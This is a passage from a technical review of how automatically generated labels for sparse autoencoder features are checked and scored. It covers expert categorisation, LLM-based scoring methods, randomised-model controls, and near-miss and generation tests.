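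High agreement is weak evidence that a label is complete. Three explainers could all write "the word 'stop'" and omit the negation before it, and S would still be 1. Kim and colleagues recognise that explainers may share biases, and they use the scores as a second check. But the tests behind those scores also use random passages where the feature is silent, and these rarely expose a missing negation. People using the tool therefore still have to judge whether a label is complete.

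Three interpretability researchers, with between one and three years of experience, each worked with DECODE for about two hours. They began with pairs of features that have similar directions, and marked a pair as Incoherent Splitting if the two features divided one concept arbitrarily. They then judged which of the remaining features had labels that matched their examples, and called these Well-Explained. The rest went into three categories:

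- Missed Syntax, where the labels omit a surface pattern that the examples share, such as a common word part or ending.
- Missed Context, where the labels omit a shared topic, domain or tone.
- Noisy Activation, where the examples have no coherent pattern, so the fault lies with the feature.

Missed Syntax is the closest of these to a structural omission, but its defining examples are parts of words rather than sentence structure. The missing exception for "state" doesn't count as Missed Syntax, because the expert marked that pair as Incoherent Splitting.

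Each expert gave a final category to about 100 features by hand. A classifier trained on those decisions then categorised the rest. The totals in the table cover all 16,384 features, with the number the expert categorised by hand in brackets.

| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-Explained | 8,403 (41) | 7,567 (40) | 7,319 (61) |
| Noisy Activation | 7,123 (16) | 7,369 (20) | 7,613 (25) |
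| Missed Syntax | 70 (3) | 1,187 (6) | 820 (4) |
| Missed Context | 731 (2) | 243 (3) | 590 (2) |
| Incoherent Splitting | 57 (26) | 18 (16) | 42 (14) |

The totals for Missed Syntax range from 70 to 1,187, or 0.4% to 7.2% of all features. They are too unstable to use as an estimate of the rate, because the classifier had at most six examples of the category from each expert.

To check the quality of the categories, Kim and colleagues built a reference set from the 233 features that at least one expert had categorised by hand. Claude Opus 4.8 and one of the paper's authors each categorised these features again without seeing the experts' choices, and the author consulted the model's reasons before deciding on the final categories. The set has 16 cases of Missed Syntax and 11 of Missed Context. The Missed Syntax cases make up about 7% of the set, but this figure can't be taken as a rate for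 the whole SAE because DECODE directs experts to chosen features, many of them ambiguous, rather than to a random sample. The reference categories also reflect one person's reading of the definitions.

The researchers compared the experts' results with this set using macro-F1. For each category, F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. Macro-F1 is the plain average over the five categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. A fixed rule that used only the scores and the similarity between features reached 0.36, and the experts' full results were only slightly better, at 0.37 to 0.41. But the decisions they made by hand scored 0.60 to 0.65, while the classifier's decisions scored 0.23 to 0.29.

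Pooling all three experts raised macro-F1 to 0.62, and Kim and colleagues recommend combining judgements from several people. Judging by their figures, though, the number of experts seems to have mattered less than the amount of manual work. Replacing the classifier's decisions with manual ones added a net 158 correct categories across the three sessions, while majority voting added a net nine. One expert's manual decisions scored about as well as the pooled result.

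The experts agreed moderately well with each other. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.48 to 0.66. These figures are rough because each pair of experts had categorised only 16 to 25 of the same features by hand. The experts differed mainly in how strictly they separated Well-Explained features from noisy ones.

All three nevertheless found that Noisy Activation was by far the most common failure, accounting for 84% to 89% of the features that were not Well-Explained. The fixed rule had hidden this problem because it identified only 10% of the noisy features in the reference set and classified 58% as Well-Explained. If the experts are right, most failures in this SAE come from the features themselves, so better prompts for the explainer would not fix them.

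But the noisy category may be too large. Experts choose it when they can't find a pattern, and they can miss one that is there. One expert said surface patterns were easier to overlook than semantic ones, so some cases of Missed Syntax may have been labeled noisy. Kim and colleagues also concede that output features, and features with several distinct meanings, might need their own categories. The Pythia feature that fires on function words and punctuation but promotes "her" and "she" would probably look noisy to someone who saw only its activating text.

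### An order for checking a label

These results suggest that anyone checking a single label should start by reading the activating examples, before reading the label. One DECODE expert read the explainers' shared phrases first and later had to reverse three decisions. For feature 10361, the expert found few matches for the shared phrase "missing" and rejected the label, then realised that passages such as "citation omitted" expressed the same idea and restored it. The other two experts formed their own view from the examples first and did not have this problem. Three people are too few to measure the effect, but the precaution takes almost no extra effort. It should help most with omissions, because someone who has already read the label "the word 'stop'" will find "stop" in every example and have little reason to look at the word before it.

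Surface patterns should be checked next, before topics, because people notice what a passage is about without trying. A simple table can list the trigger tokens in one column and the tokens just before them in another. The first column can reveal a repeated word or a shared word beginning or ending, and the second can reveal a required preceding token. Line breaks, punctuation and the writing system need a separate check. A shared pattern means little if most ordinary text has it too, and it may be a by-product of the topic, as "on" was for the television feature.

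The third step is to compare the feature with its neighbours, meaning features whose directions in the model are similar. The usual measure for two directions u and v is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity between two features' directions is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. By default, DECODE selects features for comparison when their similarity is above 0.40. It does this first because someone studying one feature at a time can't see the fault in a pair like "sta" and "state". For a single label, the comparison is easier once the reader has a pattern in mind, since the neighbour's examples can show where that pattern stops. The examples for feature 13143 don't reveal that "state" is an exception, but those for feature 13256 make it obvious.

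The reader has to compare the examples as well as the labels, because one label can fit many features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out that a label can describe a feature correctly without singling it out. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists 15 features in a single SAE that fire specifically on "the". If they all had the label "the word 'the'", either the features would be near duplicates or the label would leave out the conditions that separate them. Near duplicates do occur. Two of the plural-verb features in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* were active together in every context, so a shared label for them might omit nothing.

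It makes sense to wait until then to decide whether the problem is with the label or the feature. If the examples share a pattern that the label omits, the label needs rewriting. If they share no pattern, the feature may be an output feature, so the tokens it promotes are worth checking before calling it noisy. If those don't help either, a new label probably won't, and the remaining options are to ignore the feature or train a different SAE.

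Some failures can't be blamed on the label or the feature alone. "Words starting with 'sta', except 'state'" would be an accurate label for feature 13143, but the boundary would still be arbitrary, and anyone looking for all the "sta" words would need both features. In the Serbian test, labels from Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite led to nearly the same gap between the alphabets, which Karne takes as a sign that the failure lies in the features. A better label could include a warning that the feature is less reliable in Cyrillic, but an explainer would need Serbian examples to write it.

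Reading existing examples can only suggest what a label omits. One of the DECODE experts wanted to type in new text and see whether a feature fired on it. This would directly test whether feature 13143 really does not fire on "state".

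## Scoring a label with a language model

The oldest way to grade a label with a language model is simulation, which Bills and colleagues used for GPT-2 neurons. Paulo and colleagues introduced five others: detection, fuzzing, embedding, surprisal and intervention. All six methods can miss structural constraints, though the kinds they miss differ by method.

### Simulation

In simulation, the scorer reads the label and a passage, then predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the real activations:

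r = Σₜ (sₜ − s̄)(aₜ − ā) / √[ Σₜ (sₜ − s̄)² · Σₜ (aₜ − ā)² ]

Here sₜ is the predicted activation at token *t*, aₜ is the actual activation, and s̄ and ā are their averages over the test tokens. The score is 1 when the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and close to 0 when the label gives no information about the activations.

Simulation asks about individual tokens, so it penalises a label that gives the right topic but the wrong trigger. It is much weaker at exposing a missing condition on the context. EleutherAI noted that a scorer could mark "stop" in every context and still achieve a high correlation. A simplified case shows why. If predictions and activations are both just yes or no, and the feature is rare, then

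r ≈ √(precision × recall)

Suppose half the uses of "stop" in the test follow a negation. The label "the word 'stop'" then has 100% recall and 50% precision, so r is about 0.71. Real activations vary in strength, which would lower that figure somewhat. Even so, a label that omits the negation requirement could score well above the median simulation score of about 0.3 in tests by Paulo and colleagues.

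The choice of test passages can also raise the score. Researchers usually mix the strongest activating passages with random ones, because simulation costs too much to run on a large sample. When *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* repeated the scoring with only random passages, the scores fell significantly.

### Detection and fuzzing

For detection, the scorer receives the label and five unmarked passages in random order, and answers 1 or 0 for each. Paulo and colleagues tested each feature on 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of the strength range, and 100 non-activating ones. The score is the share of correct answers, which equals balanced accuracy because the two groups are the same size.

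The scorer reads the whole passage, so it can check for a required neighbouring word if the label mentions one. But it never has to identify which token the feature fires on. The label "'don't' or 'won't' before the word 'stop'" would pick out exactly the right passages for the "stop" feature, even though it names the wrong token as the trigger.

Fuzzing marks tokens in each passage with delimiters. In some passages, the marked tokens are those on which the feature fires, and in others they are randomly chosen tokens on which it doesn't. The scorer answers 1 if every marked token fits the label and 0 otherwise, and the score is again the share of correct answers. In EleutherAI's original design, all 70 passages for a feature activated it. Fifty had correct marks, and the other 20 had about as many wrong marks as an average passage had correct ones.

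Random marks seldom fall on a near miss. For the "stop" feature, they would fall on words such as "please" or "now", and a model using the label "the word 'stop'" would answer correctly every time. In EleutherAI's design, every passage also contains the required negation, so omitting the negation from the label can't cause a mistake.

Fuzzing is better suited to testing conditions on the trigger token itself. If a feature fires on tokens ending in "u" and its label is "short substrings", some wrong marks will land on other short fragments, and the scorer will accept them. But EleutherAI found in 2024 that its scorer was very poor at rejecting wrong marks, perhaps because the task was too hard. The later median of 0.76 suggests that this failure was not general, since a scorer that accepted every mark would get about 0.5 on a balanced test.

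### Embedding and surprisal

The embedding score uses a small model to convert the label and each passage into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that reflect their meaning. The passages are then ranked by the cosine similarity of their embeddings to the label's. The score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a random activating passage ranks above a random silent one. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

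Paulo and colleagues used an embedding model with 400 million parameters and found that one with 7 billion did not do significantly better. The passages are unmarked, and their embeddings mostly reflect subject matter. The embeddings of "don't stop" and "please stop" would probably be too similar for this score to detect a missing negation.

Surprisal uses a base model, which has been through general text training but no tuning to follow instructions. It measures how much more probable a passage *x* becomes when the label *z* comes before it, compared with the fixed filler text *z₀*, "Various unrelated sentences":

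V(x) = log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀)

A good label raises V more for activating passages than for silent ones, and the score is the AUROC from ranking the passages by V. A label that accurately describes wording or word order can in principle do well on surprisal, because it makes the exact sequence of tokens more probable. But V sums the changes over every token in the passage, so a general shift in topic can easily outweigh a better prediction of one word. Paulo and colleagues think their setup for this score needs improvement.

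### Intervention

Intervention scoring tests a label for what a feature makes the model write. The researchers take 30 passages and cut each one off at the first token on which the feature fires. The model then continues each passage by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature amplified. A scorer, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the results and assigns a probability to the label as the description of what the passage contains in an "amplified amount". The score is the average change in the log probability of the label:

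S = 𝔼ₓ[ log p(z | iₓ) − log p(z | gₓ) ]

Here iₓ is the text generated from passage *x* with the feature amplified, and gₓ is the normal text. A positive S means amplification makes the label a better description of the output.

A strong enough push can make almost any feature look interpretable, because the model starts to produce the same output regardless of the passage. The researchers therefore compare features at a fixed strength,

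σ = 𝔼ₓ[ D_KL( p(· | x) ‖ p′(· | x) ) ]

where p and p′ are the model's next-token probabilities before and after the push. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how far apart they are.

At equal strength, SAE features scored higher than random directions, and their own labels scored higher than labels shuffled between features. The scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so some features with poor labels for their input have clear effects on the output. A label can score well by describing the form of the output, such as feminine pronouns. The score can't test whether "stop" needs a negation before it, because it measures only what happens after the feature has fired.

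### When two scores disagree

High fuzzing with low detection usually means that a label identifies the right tokens but not the right contexts. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 9B, labeled as verbs that link a subject to additional information, that scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The feature fires on "is" in "This is needed because" and in "this is technically correct syntax". The scorer accepted these tokens when they were marked but rejected the same passages without marks. It also accepted a passage containing "is better in the long run", where the feature does not fire.

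In both activating passages, "this" comes directly before "is", and in the silent one it does not. Two passages are too few to establish this as a condition for activation, but it is worth testing. Omitting a condition would not by itself push detection below 50%, because a label that is only too broad still covers every activating passage. This label was also so vague that the scorer could not recognise the passages the label was meant to cover.

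The warning sign works best for common words. Suppose "is" makes up 1% of tokens and "stop" makes up 0.01%. A random 32-token passage would contain "is" 28% of the time and "stop" only 0.3% of the time. Among 100 random silent passages, a label that covered every "is" would make about 28 mistakes, lowering its detection score to about 86%, while a label that covered every "stop" would usually make none. If the trigger word is rare, a label can score high on both detection and fuzzing while omitting the condition entirely.

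A high fuzzing score with a low simulation score can show that a label doesn't specify exactly where the feature fires. One label, for web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. Most of the random wrong marks fell outside the addresses, so the scorer could easily reject them. To simulate the feature, the scorer had to predict which part of the address was active, which the label didn't specify.

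Comparing the simulation score with the embedding score helps separate form from topic. A label about logical operators and conjunctions scored 0.73 on simulation but 0.43 on embedding. The scorer correctly picked out "plus" in several sentences whose topics had little to do with logic or grammar. Another label, for words that connect clauses or indicate movement, scored 0.74 on embedding but 0.04 on simulation. Most of the activating passages mentioned movement, but the scorer chose the wrong words in them.

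A high detection score with a low fuzzing score suggests that the label fits the passages but not the tokens that activate the feature. If a feature fired only on commas in recipes, the label "cookery" could score well on detection, but a fuzzing scorer would reject the correctly marked commas.

### How far the scores agree

Paulo and colleagues compared the scores of 800 labels using Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two scores rank the same labels.

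| | Detection | Simulation | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Simulation | | | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 |

Fuzzing and simulation scores agree well because both depend on identifying tokens. Embedding and surprisal scores also agree with each other but have little in common with simulation. Detection falls between the two pairs. EleutherAI reported an early correlation of 0.61 between simulation and the average of detection and fuzzing, but averaging those two scores hid how differently they relate to simulation.

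Agreement between scores doesn't show that they are right about form, since detection, embedding and surprisal all share the weakness of random silent passages.

The researchers also had people rate how well 81 labels fitted particular passages, 700 in total. Fuzzing scores correlated best with the ratings, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60, detection at 0.59, surprisal at 0.34 and embedding at 0.32. But the four-point scale ran from a label unrelated to the text to one that describes the activation of the tokens, and raters were not asked whether the label also fitted text on which the feature was inactive. If a feature activated on "stop" only in "don't stop", the label "the word 'stop'" could still get the top rating on every passage where it did.

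### What scoring costs

Simulation costs far more than the alternatives. The table gives the estimates of Paulo and colleagues for scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each.

| Score | Input tokens per feature | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
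| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The cheaper form of simulation needs the model's probabilities for the tokens in the prompt, which the providers of leading closed models did not supply. Embedding would cost about $50 for the same number of features. The prices are out of date, but the token counts still show the relative cost. Fuzzing and detection together cost much less than simulation, so a researcher can run both and see where their scores differ.

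### Label, feature and scorer

It is natural to read a score as a grade for the label, but it also depends on the feature and the scorer. Paulo and colleagues gave three scorers the same labels and obtained these median scores:

| Scorer | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |

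Replacing the 8B scorer with the 70B one added six points on fuzzing and four on detection. Replacing the 8B explainer with the 70B one had added just as much. A gain of that size could therefore come from better labels or from a better scorer applied to the same labels, so scores from different scorers are not directly comparable.

The choice of feature affects the score even more. With the same explainer and scorer, features from a large Gemma 2 9B SAE had a median fuzzing score of 0.76. The model's neurons had a median of 0.62, even when the test counted only the 32 most active neurons at each token. Neurons are harder to describe than SAE features, so better labels would probably not close the whole gap.

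Weak scorers are a particular problem for labels about form, because a scorer can have the same trouble with spelling as an explainer. The label "tokens ending in 'u'" may be exactly right and still score lower than a vaguer label about the usual topic of the passages. A low score is therefore a reason to examine the label, the feature and the scorer, since it doesn't show which one is at fault.

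### Scoring a feature without a label

One way to evaluate a feature separately from its label is to test it without a label. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) counts a feature as interpretable if a person who has seen some passages that activate it can tell other activating passages from non-activating ones, whether or not anyone can put the pattern into words.

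Their main test, intruder detection, presents five passages of 32 tokens. Four activate the feature at a similar strength, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. Delimiters enclose the active tokens in those four passages and random tokens in the intruder. The evaluator must pick the intruder and has a one-in-five chance of guessing correctly.

The researchers did the task themselves for 105 features from SAEs trained on SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters. They were right 64% of the time, and 78% when the activating passages came from the strongest tenth. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on only one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the features similarly (correlation 0.83), though it tended to score them as less interpretable. Llama 3.1 8B got only 27% right, so the score still depends on the evaluator even without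 a label.

The intruder test helps locate the cause of a low label score. If evaluators can find the intruder but the label scores badly, the feature has a recognisable pattern, and the problem is more likely to be the label or the scorer. If capable evaluators can't find the intruder, rewriting the label will probably not help.

Intruder detection can miss the same structural conditions that fuzzing misses. For example, if "stop" is marked in four passages and "table" in the fifth, anyone could find the intruder without noticing the negation. Consistent with this, human accuracy on the task correlated more strongly with fuzzing (0.77) than with detection (0.48).

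In a variation, all five passages activated the feature, and Llama 3.1 70B had to find the one that activated it at a different strength. It found a weak passage among four of the strongest 51% of the time, but a strong passage among weak ones only about 13% of the time. If the feature either fired or didn't, and firing always meant the same thing, both figures should have been near the chance level of 20%. A label that fits the strongest passages may therefore describe something that the weak ones lack.

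Paulo and Belrose also tested example embedding, a method that needs less compute and measures whether activating passages are closer to each other than to non-activating ones. Its scores had a correlation of 0.78 with human intruder detection after they trained the embedding model on similar tasks, but only 0.42 without that training. They suspect that, without it, the model did not process the marks around active tokens correctly.

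### Random models and random SAEs

If label scores measured how well researchers had uncovered what a model learned, they should be low for a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

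- the normal trained model;
- the model at the start of its training;
- a version with every weight replaced by random numbers on the same scale as the trained weights;
- a version with random weights except in the tables that convert tokens into vectors and back;
- a control in which each token received a new random vector every time it appeared.

Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored labels for 100 features from each SAE. The fuzzing scores for the three randomised versions were much closer to the trained model's than to the control's. A high average score therefore does not show that an SAE has found something the model learned.

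This seems to happen because many features fire on a single token. Even in a random model, a given token always starts from the same vector, so an SAE can find a direction for it. Such features are easy to label and score. In the control, a token no longer always starts from the same vector. Bricken and colleagues had similarly found in 2023 that an SAE trained on a small random model produced many single-token features, along with others they could not interpret.

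Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of each feature's activation over tokens:

H = −Σᵥ pᵥ log pᵥ

Here pᵥ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token *v* in its strongest examples. The entropy H is 0 for a feature that fires on one token and rises as the activation spreads over more. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the randomised ones. Features with higher entropy tended to have lower fuzzing scores. Only the trained model had features that fired on many different tokens and still matched their labels well. Similar averages had hidden this difference, and the researchers explicitly do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from training.

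An SAE can therefore get a high average score from features whose labels need only name a word, not describe a structural constraint. Even these labels can miss the word. In the strongest examples for one feature of a fully randomised model, the active token was always "Stark", as in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark", but the label described nouns for people or entities with authority over something and did not mention "Stark".

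Randomizing the SAE instead of the model gives a different result. Paulo and colleagues used an SAE with random, untrained directions on a trained model and got median scores of 0.55 for fuzzing and 0.54 for detection, barely above chance. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with some parts held at or near random values. For each SAE, GPT-4o mini labeled 200 features and, much as in detection, classified 50 passages that activated each feature and 50 random passages that didn't. A fully trained SAE averaged 0.90, and one whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting points averaged 0.88.

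That small gap is weaker evidence against label scores than it appears. Training could freely change the encoder, which determines when a feature fires. It could also change the decoder somewhat, because the rule required only a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction. A direction can meet that rule and still have a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any other direction, whereas the similarity between two random directions in this model is typically about 0.02.

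Fixing the encoder at random values is a more relevant comparison for labels of activating text, and it had a much larger effect, with only about 30% of that SAE's features scoring above 0.7. Since the random encoder did not learn which text to respond to, even those scores show that a label can pass this test without describing anything the SAE learned in training.

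## Testing a label against near misses

A broad label can score perfectly against random text, and it can even beat an exact label if the scorer makes mistakes. In a hypothetical test of the "stop" feature, 50 passages activate the feature and 50 are random passages that lack the word "stop". The broad label "the word 'stop'" and the exact label "the word 'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" both achieve a balanced accuracy of 100%. Suppose 25 of the random passages are then replaced with near misses such as "please stop" and "the bus stop". The exact label still scores 100%, but the broad label accepts all 25 near misses. It therefore misclassifies half of the non-activating passages, and its balanced accuracy falls to 75%.

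This assumes that the scorer applies both labels perfectly. A longer label is harder to apply, so suppose that with the exact label the scorer recognises only 85% of the activating passages but still rejects every silent one. The exact label then scores 92.5% on both tests, which is lower than the other label on the first test and higher on the second.

| Label | Random passages only | Half near misses |
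|---|---|---|
| "stop" (too broad) | 100% | 75% |
| Exact label, applied perfectly | 100% | 100% |
| Exact label, 85% of activating passages recognised | 92.5% | 92.5% |

In general, let *m* be the share of activating passages that the scorer misses with the exact label, and *h* the share of silent passages that are near misses. Then

exact label: 1 − m/2

broad label: 1 − h/2

The exact label wins only if *h* is larger than *m*, which here requires at least eight near misses among the 50 silent passages. Randomly chosen passages will almost never include that many. If "stop" makes up 0.01% of tokens, as assumed earlier, only about one in seven sets of 50 random passages would contain the word at all.

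Overly broad labels are common enough to justify testing against near misses. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* measured the precision and recall of its labels, using a regular expression (a formal pattern for matching text) as the ground truth. Roughly half of the features had almost perfect labels, and the rest had labels with high recall but lower precision, to varying degrees. Regular expressions describe only surface patterns, so the result is most informative about features that fit such patterns.

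The paper also describes a case in which existing passages can't expose a label's error. If a feature fires on "Tom" only after "Hello", and the dataset never contains "Tom" anywhere else, the explainer will probably omit "Hello". The label will still get a perfect score because the dataset has no other "Tom" to test it on. Someone has to write a near miss, such as a passage where "Tom" follows a different word.

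### Silent sentences that resemble the activating ones

When near misses exist in the dataset, searching for them is easier than writing them. In their 2025 work on falsifying labels, Ma and colleagues chose sentences that did not activate a feature but were similar to ones that did. They report that these sentences were better at exposing wrong labels, and that the test revealed biases in existing labelling methods.

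Whether this exposes a missing structural constraint depends on how the sentences are similar. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* describes them as semantically matched. A search for sentences close in meaning to "don't stop now" might return "please stop now", which would expose the missing negation. It might also return "keep going", which would not, because the broad label correctly predicts no activation on any passage without "stop". To test a condition on context, the sentence that leaves the feature inactive has to contain the trigger word.

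Ma and colleagues also replaced the single-phrase label with a structured label made of components, partly because one phrase often fails to cover a feature with several meanings. They then used a tree-based method to refine the label over several rounds. Both changes improved label quality in their experiments. For the "stop" feature, a structured label could list the word and the preceding negation as separate components, so a tester could check each one separately.

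Other features in the same SAE are another source of near misses. Large SAEs often split one broad feature into several narrower ones, so a feature with a similar direction may well fire on exactly the text that the broad label wrongly covers. In 2024, EleutherAI tried taking near misses from neighbouring features, which it found by cosine similarity. But two similar features can fire on the same passage, which then isn't a counterexample, and EleutherAI's early version did not fully account for this.

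The harder passages in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* avoid this problem because the labeled feature does not activate on them. For each label, the paper uses up to 50 of these passages, up to 50 activating passages, and 50 random non-activating ones. It reports separate scores for the random and hard passages, which is more useful than a combined score because the gap between the two shows how much of a label's success depends on easy cases.

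### Passages written from the label

A tester can also have a language model write text to fit the label, as in the input test by Gur-Arieh and colleagues. In EleutherAI's earlier version, called generation scoring, the model writes ten passages and the score is the number that activate the feature. EleutherAI tried it on 300 labels for GPT-2 features. A significant fraction scored zero, and EleutherAI suggested that the generator was too weak or that the labels omitted critical context. The labels that *SAEExplainer* criticises, about web development and third-person singular verbs, failed a similar test.

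Generating passages from a label is good at exposing labels that are too broad, but it can't expose labels that are too narrow. If the label is "the word 'stop'", a model will write about bus stops and full stops, and the feature mostly won't activate. If the label is "the word 'stop' after 'don't'", every passage will activate the feature, but the label misses that the feature also activates on "won't stop". A detection test on activating passages catches this second error, so the two tests work better together.

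Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, combined a generation test with three other measures. Their first measure, clarity, compares passages written from the label with random passages from ordinary text:

G = | 2P − 1 |

P is the probability that a random model-written passage activates the feature more strongly than a random ordinary one. G is 1 if the two groups separate completely and 0 if they don't separate at all. Puri and colleagues take the comparison passages from ordinary text because a model told to avoid a concept may write unnaturally.

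Suppose one in ten passages written from the label "the word 'stop'" contains the required negation, and the feature activates on those passages but not on the others or on any ordinary text. If ties count as half, P is 0.1 + 0.9/2 = 0.55, so clarity is only 0.1. The too-narrow label would get a clarity of 1.

Two more measures use natural passages, some with the highest activations and some with lower ones. A language model rates each passage for how clearly it expresses the label: not at all, partially or clearly. Puri and colleagues discard the partial cases and calculate responsiveness from the rest, using the same formula as clarity. Purity uses the same passages, ranked by activation:

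AP = Σⱼ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) · pⱼ

pⱼ is the share of the first *j* ranked passages that express the label, and rⱼ is the share of all passages expressing the label that appear among those first *j*. If only two passages express the label, and they rank first and third, purity is ½ · 1 + ½ · ⅔, or about 0.83.

FADE's precision and recall reverse the roles used in detection. FADE treats the feature as a classifier and measures how well the feature picks out text that fits the label. Its precision is therefore the share of strongly activating passages that fit the label, which is the label's recall in the sense used above. A label that is too broad scores well on FADE's precision.

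The last measure, faithfulness, tests whether changing the feature's activity makes the model write more text that fits the label:

F = max( R_max − R₀, 0 ) / (1 − R₀)

R_max is the largest share of outputs that fit the label at any setting, and R₀ is the share that fit with the feature turned off. A score based on these shares, like intervention scoring, can't show which neighbouring word the feature requires.

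In one of Puri and colleagues' examples, the label misses a structural constraint. The feature fires on the expression "under someone's belt", as in "ten years under her belt", but its label was just "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high, but clarity was low because text written about belts did not reliably activate the feature. Presumably the natural sample contained too few mentions of seat belts and leather belts to lower responsiveness and purity. Testing the label only on natural text would have missed the problem.

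The rating step may also remove near misses. When GPT-4o rated passages against Neuronpedia labels, it marked 24,766 as partial matches and 19,716 as clear ones. A passage that has the right word in the wrong setting could easily count as partial, and FADE would drop it. Smaller models are also least reliable on partial matches. GPT-4o mini, the usual evaluator in the study, agreed with GPT-4o on only 44.8% of the passages that GPT-4o marked as partial, compared with 93.4% of those it marked as not expressing the label.

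Puri and colleagues ran FADE on about 1,000 random features from one layer of each model or SAE. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they compared all the sampled labels with the 10% that scored best on simulation. The top 10% scored only slightly better on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. Choosing labels by simulation score would therefore have done little to remove bad ones, at least for these neurons.

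### Passages written from the examples

If text written from a label doesn't activate a feature, either the label or the feature could be at fault. To separate these causes, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested features without labels in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 activating examples for each feature, each with ten tokens on either side of the trigger, and asked for ten similar new passages. A feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it.

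In early trials, they also put an automatic label in the prompt, which made the new passages less likely to activate the feature. After reading samples, they suspected that some labels were too general and imprecise. If so, the labels left out a condition that the examples contained, and adding a label made the generator less likely to meet it. They call this finding preliminary, but it is unusually direct evidence that a label can carry less information than the examples it summarizes.

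The main test used an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with high label scores (at least 0.9), 82 (6%) fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 (2%) fired on at most a fifth. The correlation between label scores and sensitivity was only 0.24, although Tian and colleagues attribute many of the low label scores among sensitive features to noisy scoring.

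To check whether the generator had written bad passages, the researchers showed people some activating examples and one new passage, without saying where the new passage came from. Of the 62 passages that failed to activate the feature, the raters judged 79% indistinguishable from the examples and only one unrelated. They judged 83% of the passages that did activate the feature indistinguishable.

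Tian and colleagues conclude that the features were at fault. That fits features such as the one for "sta" words, which skips "state" for no apparent reason. But an overlooked structural constraint could produce the same result. A person comparing "please stop" with several examples of "don't stop" might also miss the negation, especially when judging general similarity. The ratings show only that any difference between the passages isn't obvious.

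If a feature fires on five of the ten new passages, the other five can serve as near misses, since they were written from the same examples in a similar style. A condition that holds in all five passages where the feature fires and in none of the others is a good candidate for what the label omits. If no such condition turns up, the feature is more likely to have an arbitrary gap.

Sensitivity doesn't measure whether a feature stays inactive when it should, so it can't replace a test of precision. The sensitivity test also excludes many features with complex conditions. The researchers kept a feature only if they found 15 activating examples in two million tokens and the feature still fired on at least 90% of those examples after shortening. In the million-feature SAEs, this filter removed 79% of features on average. A feature that depends on a word 15 tokens back would probably fail the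 second condition. The researchers acknowledge that their filter may favour simpler features.

Average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew wider in all seven SAE designs tested. Wider SAEs may therefore need more careful labels as well as more labels.

### Telling a feature from its neighbours

Neighbouring features can also show whether a label singles out its own feature. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, Jordan McCann proposes a score for this after finding that many features in a set of human annotations had the same label. An ordinary detection score can't reveal the problem, because two features that have the same label and fire on the same test passages must get the same score.

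Discrimination scoring begins by finding the *k* features most similar to the feature *f*. For each neighbour *g*, the tester collects pairs of passages. In each pair, *f* fires on t⁺ but *g* doesn't, and *g* fires on t⁻ but *f* doesn't. A judge model reads the label for *f* and gives the probability J that the feature fires on each passage. The score is

S = (1/k) · Σ_g P[ J(t⁺) > J(t⁻) ]

Suppose a neighbour of the "stop" feature fires on "stop" in polite requests. One pair might be "don't stop singing" and "please stop singing". The label "the word 'stop'" fits both passages equally well, so the judge will be right about half the time, whereas with the exact label it should be right every time.

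McCann estimates that with eight neighbours and four pairs for each, the score would take roughly 32 times as much compute as a single detection score. He did not run it with a judge model, so no results show that it works. He also suggests dividing a label's detection score by the number of features that have the same label. This correction requires no extra model calls, but it would lower an accurate label's score just because the SAE contains near duplicates.

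The method of choosing neighbours could be a problem for structural constraints. McCann measures similarity by how often two features fire together:

Jaccard(f, g) = (passages on which both fire) / (passages on which either fires)

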